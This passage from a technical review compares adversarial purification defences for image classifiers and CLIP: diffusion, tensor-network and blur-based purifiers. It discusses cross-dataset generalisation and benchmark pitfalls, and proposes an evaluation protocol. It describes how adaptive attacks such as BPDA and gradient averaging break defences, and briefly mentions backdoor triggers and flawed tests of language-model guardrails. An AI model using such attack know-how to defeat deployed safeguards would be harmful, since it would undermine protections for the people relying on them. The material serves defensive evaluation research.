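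Most of ADBM's benefit comes from training on examples that fool the classifier. When Li and colleagues generated the perturbations without the classifier, the average was 50.1%, only a point above DiffPure's. They also proved that if the training loss fell to zero, a single denoising step would recover the clean image exactly. But the training loss covers only the kind of perturbation used in training, so the proof doesn't extend to other attacks.

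*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Score-Based Optimization*, a 2023 purification paper, combined a pretrained diffusion prior with a likelihood term that models the perturbation. Wesego and Rooshenas (2025), in *Adversary Aware Optimization for Robust Defense*, object that such defences treat adversarial changes as generic corruption. Their defence, AAOpt, therefore uses adversarial examples to learn the likelihood term, rather than the prior.

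A made-up example shows how such a term can help or hurt. Suppose an attacked picture was originally a cat, but the image prior makes a dog twice as likely. If the change from the cat to the input looks ten times more like a known attack than the change from the dog, the odds become five to one for the cat. Now suppose the attacker switches to a kind of perturbation missing from the training examples, and the term makes the cat's change ten times less likely than the dog's. The odds are then twenty to one for the dog, which is worse than the two to one the purifier would give without any knowledge of attacks.

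### Norm: one setting against two attacks

Lin and colleagues compared defences under both common norms on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack. The classifier was a ResNet-50:

| Defence | Standard accuracy | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on ℓ∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% |
| Adversarial training on ℓ2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% |
| DiffPure | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% |
| AToP | 89.1% | 71.2% | 73.4% |
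| TNP | 88.3% | 73.2% | 67.0% |

TNP's average over the two attacks is 26.45 points above that of the best adversarially trained network, and Lin and colleagues present this as evidence of strong generalisation. DiffPure and AToP, which purify with a generator, have a similar lead, so the advantage comes from purification rather than from leaving out the generator. The averages are 70.1% for TNP, 70.5% for DiffPure and 72.3% for AToP, which are too close to rank on samples of about 500 images.

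DiffPure's figures come from the test in which Nie and colleagues used a noise level of 0.125 for every attack. The test also included a spatial attack, which moves pixels instead of recolouring them. DiffPure kept 55.0% accuracy against it, while the networks trained on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks kept 4.8% and 7.8%. A purifier can therefore cope with several kinds of attack without being retuned for each, though Nie and colleagues do not say how they chose 0.125.

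DiffPure's nearly equal results under the two norms probably reflect a weak attack. In Li and colleagues' stronger test, which used a different classifier and the same budgets, DiffPure scored 42.2% under ℓ∞ and 60.8% under ℓ2. Nobody has published a comparable retest of TNP.

ZeroPur assumes something about the attack's norm because it limits the change to each colour value separately. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker move a single value by about 128 steps, but ZeroPur's limit of 10/255 lets it move that value back by only ten.

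### Which defences are attack-agnostic?

Being attack-agnostic in the strict sense covers tuning as well as design. By that standard, several of these defences are agnostic in design at most:

| Defence | Attack knowledge in the design | Attack knowledge in the settings |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | None | Noise level chosen for each threat in the main tests |
| TNP | A loose bound on size | One group of settings for all classification tests, chosen after initial experiments |
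| ZeroPur | A limit on the change to each colour value | Limit set at 1.25 times the attacker's budget |
| NAPPure | The type of change, or a list of possible types | Weights chosen on attacked images |
| ADBM | Training on ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255 | Noise levels like DiffPure's |

DiffPure is the clearest case of a defence that is agnostic in design only. Nie and colleagues call it "agnostic to the threat model", and no attack influenced its generator's weights, but they adjusted t* to the attack. TNP comes closest to being agnostic in its settings as well, since Lin and colleagues used the same settings for both norms and all three datasets. They do not say whether the initial experiments they used to choose those settings included attacked images. If so, the settings also reflect some knowledge of the attack.

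## Whether model-free defences generalise better across datasets

The main argument for leaving the generator out of a purifier is that the purifier should then work equally well on any dataset. Lin and colleagues make this argument for TNP, their tensor-network purifier. It has four steps:

1. A generator favours images like the ones it was trained on.
2. On other images, it therefore distorts content that the classifier needs.
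3. A purifier that learned nothing from other images has no such preference.
4. That purifier therefore generalises better to new datasets.

"Better" in step 4 could mean higher accuracy on the new dataset or a smaller drop in accuracy from the old one. The drop alone can mislead, because a purifier that returns every input unchanged starts at 0% robust accuracy and so has no drop. The drop also depends on how difficult each dataset is. An ordinary classifier has 94.78% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 81.86% on CIFAR-100. A fair test would compare purifiers on the same new dataset with the same classifier, and include a generator trained on that dataset.

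### The CIFAR-100 test

Lin and colleagues tested DiffPure, the diffusion purifier of Nie and colleagues, on CIFAR-100 with a generator trained on CIFAR-10. It had 38.09% standard accuracy and 33.79% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 89.02% and 70.64% on CIFAR-10. TNP with a robust classifier had 71.48% standard and 44.53% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100.

These figures are consistent with the explanation that the generator turns CIFAR-100 images into members of CIFAR-10's ten classes. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 89% of its standard accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 79% on CIFAR-10. Most of the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-100 therefore occurred even without an attack, as expected if the generator distorted the images' content.

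TNP's lead over DiffPure in robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 10.74 points. (Lin and colleagues report 6.47, the average over both datasets.) But the two systems differ in their classifiers as well as their purifiers. DiffPure protected an ordinary classifier, while TNP protected one that had been adversarially trained with synthetic images. Without any purifier, TNP's classifier has 39.18% robust accuracy, which is already 5.39 points above the DiffPure system. TNP adds the other 5.35 points, so by this count the classifier accounts for about half of the lead.

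A separate result for TNP with an ordinary classifier gives a different split. Each cell shows standard accuracy, then robust accuracy, on CIFAR-100:

| Purifier | Ordinary classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.86% / 0.00% | 73.85% / 39.18% |
| DiffPure, trained on CIFAR-10 | 38.09% / 33.79% | Not tested |
| TNP | 62.30% / 44.34% | 71.48% / 44.53% |

With the ordinary classifier, TNP leads DiffPure by 10.55 points, and switching TNP to the robust classifier adds only 0.19. Both ways of splitting the gap are arithmetically correct, because the effects of the purifier and the classifier aren't additive. The 10.55-point lead is more relevant here because it comes from changing only the purifier.

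The results don't include DiffPure with the robust classifier. That classifier raised TNP's standard accuracy by nine points and might also be more accurate on images distorted by a diffusion model. If DiffPure reached about 45% robust accuracy with it, TNP would have no advantage for anyone who already had a robust classifier. If DiffPure stayed near 34%, the purifier would be responsible for the gap. A complete experiment would pair both purifiers with both classifiers and add a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-100. Without that model, the experiment couldn't separate the effect of training on the wrong images from the difficulty of purifying CIFAR-100.

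The robust classifier raised TNP's robust accuracy by 17.6 points on CIFAR-10 but by only 0.2 on CIFAR-100, which is also hard to explain. Lin and colleagues attribute the weak CIFAR-10 result to an ordinary classifier overfitting limited data. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many examples per class, so overfitting should be at least as bad there. The attack may have been weaker in one of the tests, which would make the 10.55-point lead less reliable.

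### A conflicting result for the same purifier

Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, did include generators trained on the right dataset. They compared DiffPure with two purifiers that are also trained networks but not diffusion models. One is their own masked autoencoder, MAEP. Its training repeats three steps:

1. Attack a training image and hide half of it, in patches of 2 by 2 pixels.
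2. Have the network reconstruct the whole image from the visible half.
3. Adjust the network to bring the reconstruction closer to the clean original.

In use, nothing is hidden. The other purifier, DISCO, also learns to turn attacked images back into clean ones. All three protected an ordinary WideResNet, and each cell again shows standard, then robust accuracy:

| Test set and training set | DiffPure | DISCO | MAEP |
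|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained on CIFAR-10 | 89.58% / 89.45% | 89.26% / 85.33% | 92.30% / 88.73% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on CIFAR-100 | 94.50% / 69.00% | 89.78% / 87.44% | 91.58% / 84.73% |
| CIFAR-100, trained on CIFAR-100 | 61.98% / 61.19% | 69.78% / 76.91% | 73.67% / 76.22% |
| CIFAR-100, trained on CIFAR-10 | 81.00% / 40.00% | 72.50% / 69.22% | 75.37% / 68.75% |

The attacker in these tests did not know about the purifier, which is why some robust accuracies can exceed the standard ones. The robust accuracies are therefore weak evidence of security, but the standard accuracies are measured without an attack, so they still show how each purifier affects accuracy on clean images.

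These results for DiffPure contradict the earlier test. With a generator trained on CIFAR-10 in front of an ordinary WideResNet, standard accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 81.00% here but 38.09% in the test by Lin and colleagues. Differences between the attacks can't explain a 43-point gap in standard accuracy. The 81.00% is also higher than the 61.98% obtained with a generator trained on CIFAR-100, which is the opposite of what we would expect from step 2.

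A lower noise level in the cross-dataset tests could explain this. With less noise, DiffPure would leave clean images almost untouched and remove less of the perturbation, which matches the results in both directions. DiffPure's cross-dataset figures are all multiples of half a percent, which suggests a sample of about 200 images. Two versions of ScoreOpt, another diffusion purifier, had 57.55% and 54.87% standard accuracy after the same move from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100. How much a purifier distorts images therefore seems to depend heavily on how it uses its generator.

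The next table shows how many points of standard accuracy each purifier costs, compared with the same classifier without a purifier. It combines the tests above with the ZeroPur results of Liu and colleagues:

| Purifier | Loss on CIFAR-10 | Loss on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, ResNet-18 | 16.8 | 22.1 |
| TNP, WideResNet | 12.5 | 19.6 |
| ZeroPur, ResNet-18 | 0.5 | 19.1 |
| ZeroPur, WideResNet | 2.0 | 9.7 |
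| DiffPure, generator trained on the test dataset | 5.2 | 19.7 |
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 generator (Lin and colleagues) | 5.8 | 43.8 |

Every purifier in the table does more damage on CIFAR-100, including the ones without a generator, probably because telling a hundred classes apart takes more of the detail that purifiers remove. TNP's loss on CIFAR-100 is almost identical to that of DiffPure with a suitable generator. About 20 of the 43.8 points in the last row might therefore have been lost with any training data, and the other 24 or so because the generator was the wrong one. This is a rough estimate across separate studies, but it supports a narrower claim than the one in step 4, which is that TNP does less damage than a generator trained on the wrong images and about as much as one trained on the right ones.

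### Why some trained purifiers transfer well

MAEP and DISCO also learned from a particular dataset, but changing the dataset affected them much less. On CIFAR-100, training on CIFAR-10 instead of CIFAR-100 lowered their robust accuracy against the unaware attacker by 7.5 and 7.7 points, compared with 21.2 for DiffPure. Their standard accuracy rose slightly.

MAEP also worked across a much larger change of dataset. Chen and Lu trained it on CIFAR-10's 32-by-32-pixel images and tested it on ImageNet against an attack of size 4/255. It reached 77.84% standard and 70.62% robust accuracy, compared with 77.97% and 73.94% for a version trained on ImageNet.

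The explanation may lie in what these purifiers learn. A diffusion model learns what clean images look like and moves its input towards them. MAEP trains on attacked images paired with their clean originals, so it learns more about the perturbations to remove, and these may look similar across datasets. MAEP also changes images less, which makes it less likely to destroy content, whatever the image shows. On ImageNet, its reported signal-to-noise ratio corresponds to a typical change of about 4.6 steps per colour value, compared with 13.5 for DiffPure.

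MAEP therefore depends less on familiar images but more on the attacks used in its training, so a defence that generalises better across datasets can generalise worse across attacks.

### Broader generators and unfamiliar images

CIFAR-10 is an extreme case because it has only ten classes. A generator trained on a wider range of images should be less likely to turn a tulip into a frog. However, a wide range of subjects does not guarantee variety in other respects, such as colour. Chen and Lu recoloured ImageNet photographs in the styles of 20 other images, so that a familiar object might have an unfamiliar colour. The diffusion purifiers lost about twice as much accuracy on these pictures as MAEP did.

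They attribute this to a difference in training. Developers often alter the colours of a classifier's training images, but rarely those of a generator's, because the generator would then produce unnatural pictures. The classifier can therefore recognise an oddly coloured cat to which the generator assigns a low probability. This supports steps 1 and 2 even for a generator trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

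Few large generators have been available for testing. Serez and colleagues noted in 2024 that no open-source model of the kind they used had been trained on very large amounts of data, and they tested smaller ones on faces and cars. Zhang and colleagues' CLIPure-Diff uses a broadly trained component, DALL·E 2's diffusion model, but it changes embeddings instead of pixels. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how a broadly trained image generator would handle unfamiliar pictures.

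Work on specialised images mostly adapts the defence to its field, so it doesn't test a general-purpose generator. *Universal Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing Based on Pre-trained Denoising Diffusion Models* (2023) purifies satellite images with a separate diffusion model for each of four datasets. "Universal" refers to the range of attacks, since each dataset's model handled seven kinds. In medicine, *Secure yet fragile* applies CLIPure and the counterattack of Xing and colleagues to versions of CLIP already fine-tuned on medical images. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models as a Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (2023) applied diffusion purification to cancer detection in tissue images, and *Purifying medical images with generative adversarial networks* (2026) proposes an older type of generator.

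*MedFedPure* (2025) limits the distortion in another way. It uses a masked autoencoder to detect suspicious brain scans and a diffusion model to purify only those, so normal scans that pass the detector are not distorted. The protection then depends on the detector, which an informed attacker would also try to fool.

### Hand-built priors have a domain too

Step 3 is true of learned preferences, but a purifier's design can favour some kinds of data as well. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) includes a useful comparison on a large version of CLIP. One defence is a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail and learns nothing. The other, TeCoA, fine-tunes CLIP on adversarial examples:

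| Images | CLIP alone | Low-pass filter | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 69.9% / 0.6% | 64.2% / 43.2% | 69.2% / 67.5% |
| Textures | 53.2% / 0.7% | 48.9% / 35.2% | 33.2% / 32.5% |
| Satellite images | 54.8% / 0.1% | 53.2% / 19.0% | 19.3% / 19.2% |
| Tissue samples | 49.6% / 0.2% | 49.9% / 48.8% | 59.1% / 58.7% |

On satellite images, TeCoA lowers CLIP's standard accuracy by 35 points, while the filter lowers it by less than two. This fits the argument that a defence that learned nothing generalises better, although TeCoA changes the classifier and isn't a purifier. But the filter's robust accuracy falls from 43.2% on everyday photographs to 19.0% on satellite images, about the same as TeCoA's. Image difficulty can't fully explain this drop, because CLIP alone is about as accurate on textures as on satellite images, yet the filter's robust accuracy on textures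 is 35.2%.

The tissue results are uninformative for the filter, because its 48.8% is no better than guessing between two classes. The filter's other robust accuracy figures are probably too high, since attacking through it is as easy as attacking through a blur.

The counterattack defence for CLIP, which also uses no generator, varies even more between datasets. In one test by Xing and colleagues, its robust accuracy was 28.51% on CIFAR-10, 9.06% on CIFAR-100 and 6.75% on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Its standard accuracy was 81.18%, 56.34% and 51.85%, so robust accuracy fell proportionally much more than the datasets' increasing difficulty would suggest.

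ZeroPur's settings appear to be another sign of dependence on the dataset. Liu and colleagues chose these values for λ₁, the weight on following the blur-based guide, and λ₂, the weight on leaving the image unchanged:

| Dataset and classifier | λ₁ | λ₂ | λ₁ / λ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.0001 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.001 | 100 | 0.00001 |
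| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.0002 | 10 | 0.00002 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.000015 | 1 | 0.000015 |

However, ZeroPur uses only the sign of the gradient to decide whether to raise or lower each colour value, so only the ratio of the two weights matters. Between the two CIFAR datasets, this ratio is the same with ResNet-18 and differs by a factor of two with the WideResNet. Changing the classifier on CIFAR-10 changes it by a factor of ten. The settings therefore depend more on the classifier than on the dataset.

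ZeroPur doesn't necessarily generalise well across datasets. With the same ratio and the same type of network, it lowered standard accuracy by 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 19.1 on CIFAR-100. The purifier's code and effective weights were the same, so the difference must come from the images and what the classifier learned about them.

Hand-built image priors fail more completely on data that are not images. In a table of wines with columns for acidity, sugar and alcohol, a smoothness filter would blend each wine's sugar value with the neighbouring acidity and alcohol values. Reordering the columns would change the filter's output without changing the information in the table. Word order matters in text, but neighbouring words don't usually have similar meanings, so averaging them makes no sense either.

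TNP would have the same problem with a table, because its pooling step assumes that neighbouring values are related. Goldblum and colleagues found in 2023 that vision networks can generalise on tables rearranged as images, but those networks learned from labelled examples of each table, while TNP has only a single input.

Sensor readings over time suit model-free defences better, since consecutive values are often close. *ADS Guard*, a defence for systems that detect whether rooms are occupied, still learns its purifier from clean and attacked sensor sequences. A hand-built filter would have to assume how quickly genuine readings can change, and someone entering a room may change them abruptly.

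### Fields with too little data for a generator

A stronger case for model-free purification is that some fields may not have enough data to train a generator. *OTAD* (Gai, Wang and Zhang, 2024) argues that training one can be hard on small datasets with unusual noise or missing values, such as measurements of gene activity in single cells. It concludes that purification may not suit every kind of data.

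Gai and colleagues' own defence, OTAD, compares each input with similar training examples and computes features that change only gradually as the input changes. It is not a purifier. On measurements from retinal cells, it had 86.6% standard and 73.9% robust accuracy, compared with 81.6% and 67.9% for adversarial training. Gai and colleagues tested no purifier on these data because they expected generative models to be hard to use there, so that expectation remains untested.

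The retinal dataset is also a weak example of scarce data. It contains 82,122 cells, more than the 60,000 images in CIFAR-10, and each cell has only 500 values, compared with 3,072 for each image. If a generator fails on it, noise or missing values are more likely causes than the number of examples. The paper's red wine dataset, with 11 measurements for each of 1,599 wines, fits the argument better.

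Even where data are plentiful, every new generator takes time and computing power to train. Chen and Lu note that a well-trained diffusion model is often unavailable for a new dataset and takes substantial resources to build, especially when the data are few or varied. A model-free purifier avoids this training, but somebody still has to find a suitable prior. Smoothness across the columns of a table would be a poor prior for gene activity. A biologist might instead assume that certain genes tend to be active together, which would bring in external information from expert knowledge.

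MAEP suggests that a purifier trained on other images could protect small image collections, as an alternative to training a generator or using a hand-built filter. Transferring its purifier from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet lowered robust accuracy by only about three points against an attacker unaware of the defence. Both datasets contain everyday photographs, though, so the result does not show that such a purifier would work on medical scans.

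## How to evaluate defences that use different information

Purifiers that use different information tend to need different attacks, so a higher robust accuracy may only mean that the attack was weaker. Some developers argue that leaving out a pretrained model makes a purifier harder to attack. Lin and colleagues write that their tensor-network purifier, TNP, "has no fixed model parameters" and is therefore harder to attack, whether or not the attacker can see inside the system.

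### Is a purifier without fixed parameters harder to attack?

TNP computes new parameters for every image, but it uses the same procedure each time, with the ranks, objective and number of steps fixed for a given task. The purifier is therefore an ordinary function g(x′, r), where r stands for any random starting values. The fitted parameters are intermediate results. Anyone with the code can run g on any image and see how changing the image changes the output. A black-box attacker needs only the system's outputs.

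By Kerckhoffs' principle, a tester should assume that the attacker has TNP's code and all its settings. Only r can stay secret, because the defender can draw a new value each time.

Lin and colleagues are right that attacking TNP takes a lot of computation. Each step of a full attack has to run a fitting process that takes about 12 seconds, and computing gradients through it takes more time and memory. But this also makes TNP harder to test, and a tester who stops too early will report a robust accuracy that is too high.

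A 2021 paper made a similar argument for a defence that adds small offsets to a network's internal features and fits new offsets for every input. It argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible because the attack would have to push the offsets towards zero, and because the gradients of the fitting process were too hard to compute. Croce and colleagues rejected both reasons in 2022, since the defence can fail even when the offsets are not zero, and an attacker can approximate the gradients. They let the defence fit its offsets, held those fixed, and took the gradient of the final pass through the network. With a budget of 2/255, this attack lowered accuracy to 9.5%, compared with 34.5% under an attack that ignored the defence. A stronger version of PGD lowered it to 5.6%.

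### Nine defences re-tested

That defence was one of nine that Croce and colleagues re-tested in 2022. All nine run an iterative procedure on each input, and seven are purifiers. These are the results for the seven purifiers on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Purifier | Reported robust accuracy | Re-tested | Classifier alone | Running time compared with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOAP (Shi and colleagues) | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518 times |
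| Score-based purifier (Yoon and colleagues) | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176 times |
| Anti-adversary (Alfarra and colleagues) | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8 times |
| Hedge Defense (Wu and colleagues) | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46 times |
| Contrastive purifier (Mao and colleagues) | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407 times |
| AID-purifier (Hwang and colleagues) | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40 times |
| Purifier by Qian and colleagues | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4 times |

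Three of the purifiers made a robust classifier slightly worse, and Anti-adversary made no difference. Anti-adversary raises the classifier's confidence in its current top class, which almost never changes the answer but does flatten the confidence scores that many attacks rely on. Croce and colleagues therefore used RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, and measured 66.6% robust accuracy both with and without the purifier.

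No single attack worked best on every defence. SOAP's reported figure came from a one-step attack on the classifier alone. The re-test used a 1,000-step attack that averaged the gradients over SOAP's intermediate images, pushing all of them towards a wrong label. Yoon and colleagues had used BPDA to test their purifier, which relies on a trained generator. Croce and colleagues computed its gradients directly and averaged them over 200 random draws.

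They also found a testing mistake that inflates a purifier's measured accuracy when the classifier behind it is already robust. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails to fool the classifier, so a tester who runs it on a robust classifier and then purifies the results is purifying mostly clean images. One of the nine defences had 60.9% accuracy when tested this way, seven points above its classifier alone. When they instead kept the strongest perturbation found for each image, even if it had failed to fool the classifier, accuracy was 52.2%, slightly below the classifier's.

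TNP's five-point gain over a robust classifier alone is about as large as the gains this mistake can produce. Lin and colleagues don't describe how their attack handled the purifier, so the gain could be real or could come from the test.

The nine defences date from 2022 or earlier, but later figures have fallen in the same way, including those for DiffPure and CLIPure, even though developers have had time to learn from the re-tests. The figure for MeanSparse, a 2024 method that adds an operation to a finished robust network, also dropped. RobustBench lists one version at 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack that includes BPDA, which is below the 73.71% listed for the network without the addition. *ReACT-CLIP* has since tested Anti-adversary on CLIP, where it averaged 14.15% accuracy at 1/255 and 0.67% at 4/255 over twelve datasets, even though the attacker ignored the defence.

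### One attack can rank purifiers wrongly

A tester might hope to make a comparison fair by using the same attack on every purifier. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* contains results that show why this can fail. The study put eight purifiers in front of the same ImageNet classifier. For each attack, it prepared adversarial examples at 4/255 on one stand-in purifier and then tried them on all eight. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded against six of them:

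| Purifier | BPDA through a diffusion purifier | True gradients through a mean filter | True gradients through a diffusion purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 77.6% | 100.0% | 94.2% |
| JPEG | 54.2% | 35.8% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 15.8% | 7.4% | 63.6% |
| Divide and Conquer | 22.6% | 9.8% | 69.6% |
| MimicDiffusion | 48.6% | 44.4% | 80.8% |
| Sample-specific noise | 64.0% | 13.2% | 91.2% |

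The last four rows are diffusion purifiers, most of which change clean images too much for BPDA's identity approximation to work well. DiffPure seems to have a 62-point advantage over the mean filter under BPDA, but the advantage is 31 points with true gradients through a diffusion purifier.

The ranking of the purifiers can also change with the purifier the attacker used to prepare the examples. The purifier with sample-specific noise looked far safer than JPEG against examples prepared on a mean filter, but JPEG did better against those prepared on a diffusion purifier. BPDA worked fairly well on both the sample-specific purifier and MimicDiffusion, so knowing whether a purifier contains a generator isn't enough to choose the right attack.

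TNP has no generator, but it changes the colour values of clean images by about nine steps on average. BPDA's approximation may therefore work as poorly for TNP as it does for diffusion purifiers. The study didn't test any tensor-network methods.

The same experiments cast more doubt on ZeroPur's Gaussian blur baseline. Liu and colleagues listed 60.35% robust accuracy for it on ImageNet. With the same attack budget and type of classifier, an attack that used true gradients through a Gaussian filter with a little added noise succeeded on 100% of images. This supports the suspicion that the gradients in Liu and colleagues' attack did not go through the blur.

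The results also suggest that keeping the purifier secret gives little protection. Examples the attacker prepared on a public diffusion purifier worked on most of the other purifiers, even though the attacker had no access to them. However, every system in this test used the same classifier, which the attacker knew completely. An attacker who also had to guess the classifier would probably do worse.

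### What RobustBench ranks and what it marks

RobustBench handles the problem of choosing attacks by restricting which defences it ranks. For example, it excludes defences with an optimisation loop. Croce and colleagues explain that computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or takes an enormous amount of computation, so these defences usually need an attack with hand-made objectives. They preferred a reliable ranking to one open to all defences, and acknowledged that the restrictions could bias the ranking. They promised to lift the restrictions if reliable standard tests became available.

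The restrictions rule out most of the purifiers discussed so far. JPEG compression has zero gradients, DiffPure uses randomness, and TNP and ZeroPur run an optimisation for each input. A plain blur would qualify, because it works like one more layer of the network.

The ranking also marks entries that use extra training data, since extra data gives a clear advantage in both standard and robust accuracy. The mark appears to cover real images from outside the benchmark's training set but not synthetic ones. The top network in the CIFAR-10 ranking for ℓ∞ attacks was trained with 300 million synthetic images, about 5,000 times as many as CIFAR-10 contains. RobustBench lists these images in a note but does not mark the entry as using extra data.

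This convention is reasonable in that a generator trained only on CIFAR-10's training images adds no photographs from elsewhere, and anyone with the same training set could produce its images. But it hides a large difference in robust accuracy. The highest entry with neither the mark nor a note about synthetic images reaches 58.09%, compared with 73.71% for the network trained on 300 million synthetic images. The two networks also differ in size and training method, so synthetic images do not explain the whole gap.

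*Rethinking RobustBench* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports a further problem that neither the mark nor the note would reveal. Large synthetic collections contain images that resemble the benchmark's test images much more closely than the original training images do. The test images with the closest matches gained the most robustness. Training on only the 1% of synthetic images most similar to the test set could give about as much robustness as training on all of them.

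Pan and colleagues conclude that benchmarks may overstate how well robustness carries over to new images. The 1% result is weaker evidence than it looks, because selecting those images requires access to the test set. It shows that a small part of the collection can supply most of the benefit, but training on the whole collection involves no such selection. Testing the same networks on newly collected photographs would directly measure how much of the robustness carries over.

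The extra-data mark also leaves out information that matters for purifiers, such as whether developers tuned settings on attacked images or whether a purifier uses the classifier's internal features. RobustBench had little need to record this, because its rules exclude most defences that would use such information.

### When the attack reveals the right answer

A test can also give a purifier information by accident. *ReACT-CLIP* calls one such error label leakage. It occurs when testers attack every image, including those the classifier already gets wrong.

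An attack creates an adversarial example by using the image's correct label and pushing the image away from it. A defence that reverses this push therefore moves the image towards the correct label. If the defence overshoots, it can make the classifier correctly label an image that it misclassified even before the attack.

Suppose the correct class scores 1 point below the leading class on a clean image, so the classifier is wrong. An attack lowers the correct class's score by 5 points, which puts it 6 points behind. A defence that reverses 80% of the attack leaves it 2 points behind, so the classifier is still wrong. A defence that reverses 140% puts it 1 point ahead. The test then records a successful defence, although the classifier misclassified the clean image and a real attacker would not have attacked it.

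To measure the effect, *ReACT-CLIP* used two earlier defences for CLIP. Both average the embeddings of several noisy copies of an image and move the image's embedding towards that average, or past it. CLIP alone classified 66.5% of clean images correctly across twelve datasets. With a strong correction, apparent accuracy under attack reached 73.5% at a perturbation size of 1/255 and 85.3% at 16/255. The same correction fixed only a handful of misclassified images that nobody had attacked, so the extra correct answers came from the attack.

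The effect was smaller at the settings that one of the defences normally uses. It added 3.7 points at 1/255, 4.5 at 4/255 and 0.5 at 16/255. Even a few points can reverse a close comparison. Label leakage also distorts tuning, because a developer who looks for the best setting under this scoring will always choose the strongest correction tried.

*ReACT-CLIP* avoids the error by attacking only images that CLIP classifies correctly. For purifiers in general, a safer rule is to count an image as robust only if the whole system, purifier included, labels it correctly both before and after the attack. Robust accuracy can then never exceed standard accuracy. Attacking the whole system also largely avoids the problem, since changes that help the defence work against the attack's objective.

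*0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) identifies a related error in tests of language-model guardrails. Some of these tests let the guardrail read the plain request that the attacker had disguised.

### A protocol for comparing purifiers

A comparison should start by listing everything each system used, including the training data for its generator and classifier and any attacked images used for tuning. Labels such as "training-free" are used too inconsistently to replace this list. *ReACT-CLIP* shows why the list should include tuning. It trains no network and keeps its settings fixed across datasets, but it tuned some of those settings on attacked images from Caltech256, one of its twelve test datasets.

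Backdoor research offers a model for such disclosure. An attacker plants a backdoor during training so that the classifier mislabels any image containing a hidden trigger. Repair methods try to remove the backdoor with a small set of trusted images, and papers state how many they use. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026), for instance, allows 2% of the training set, which would be 1,000 images for CIFAR-10. A purification paper could likewise state that it used 50,000 unlabelled images for its generator and 500 attacked ones for tuning. These numbers would be harder to compare, however, because one purifier may use labels and another a generator, while backdoor repair methods all receive the same kind of data.

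The backdoor study also gives a reason to report accuracy for each class. In one of its tests, a repair method lowered accuracy on clean images by 2.05 points overall but by 13.80 points on the worst-affected class. A generator that has seen few examples of a class could similarly lower accuracy on that class with little effect on the average.

Testers should report the classifier's accuracy without the purifier, under an attack that has the same budget and is strong enough to test an undefended network. Without this figure, readers can't tell how much of the robustness comes from the purifier. In the 2022 re-tests, this comparison showed that several purifiers with robust accuracy near 60% added no robustness.

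To find out what the generator contributes, testers have to change one part of the system at a time. A useful minimum would be four options, each with an ordinary and a robust classifier:

1. No purifier.
2. A model-free purifier.
3. A diffusion purifier with a generator trained on the test dataset's training images.
4. The same diffusion purifier with a generator trained on another dataset.

This makes eight systems, more than in the published comparison of TNP and DiffPure on CIFAR-100. Comparing options 3 and 4 shows how much using the wrong training images hurts performance, and comparing options 2 and 3 shows whether the model-free purifier has an advantage when a suitable generator exists. Using both classifiers shows whether either result depends on the classifier.

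Developers should also fix a defence's settings before they see the test attack or test dataset, because in deployment the attacker acts after the defender has committed to a design. The attack, however, should adapt to the finished defence. In the neighbouring field of attacks that reconstruct private training images from a model, *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that a substantial share of the protection reported for defences was overfitted to one fixed configuration of one attack. A model protected by a leading defence leaked more under improved attacks than an undefended model had leaked under the usual attack.

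A ban on all tuning would be too strict, though, because someone who installs a purifier may have labelled images of their own and good reason to tune on them. In that case, every method in the comparison should get the same images and the same number of tuning trials, and the inventory should list both.

A slow purifier should also be compared with a robust classifier that takes about as long to run. SOAP took 518 times as long as its classifier, and a defender with that much time could run a much larger robust network instead. On RobustBench, moving from a WideResNet-28-10 to the larger WideResNet-70-16 raises robust accuracy from 60.73% to 64.20% when both are trained with the same method and a million synthetic images.

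Each attack should continue until more steps and more random draws stop lowering the accuracy. Giving every attack the same computing time would favour slow defences. In one hour, an attacker can run a 12-second purifier 300 times, which is enough for 15 attack steps with 20 random draws each, but can run a network that takes a hundredth of a second 360,000 times. Croce and colleagues recommend further checks, such as trying attacks that use no gradients. An attack designed for the whole defence probably isn't working properly if it does no more damage than one that ignores the purifier.

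Finally, testers should check that no generator was trained on the test images. A generator that had memorised a test image could restore the original from the attacked version, but it could not do this for new images. For a generator trained on CIFAR-10, it may be enough to confirm that its developers used only the official training images. If a generator was trained on images from the web, testers need to search its training data for near-duplicates of the test images, because that data may include public test images. If they find any, they can compare the purifier's accuracy on test images with and without near-duplicates.

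### Should a ranking include only defences with equal information?

Evaluators could use the inventory to rank only defences that had the same information, which would make it easier to tell which algorithm is better. If a diffusion purifier beats TNP, the reason could be a better method or the thousands of photographs its generator was trained on. A separate ranking for methods without generators would avoid that ambiguity and let researchers without large datasets or computing budgets compete on equal terms.

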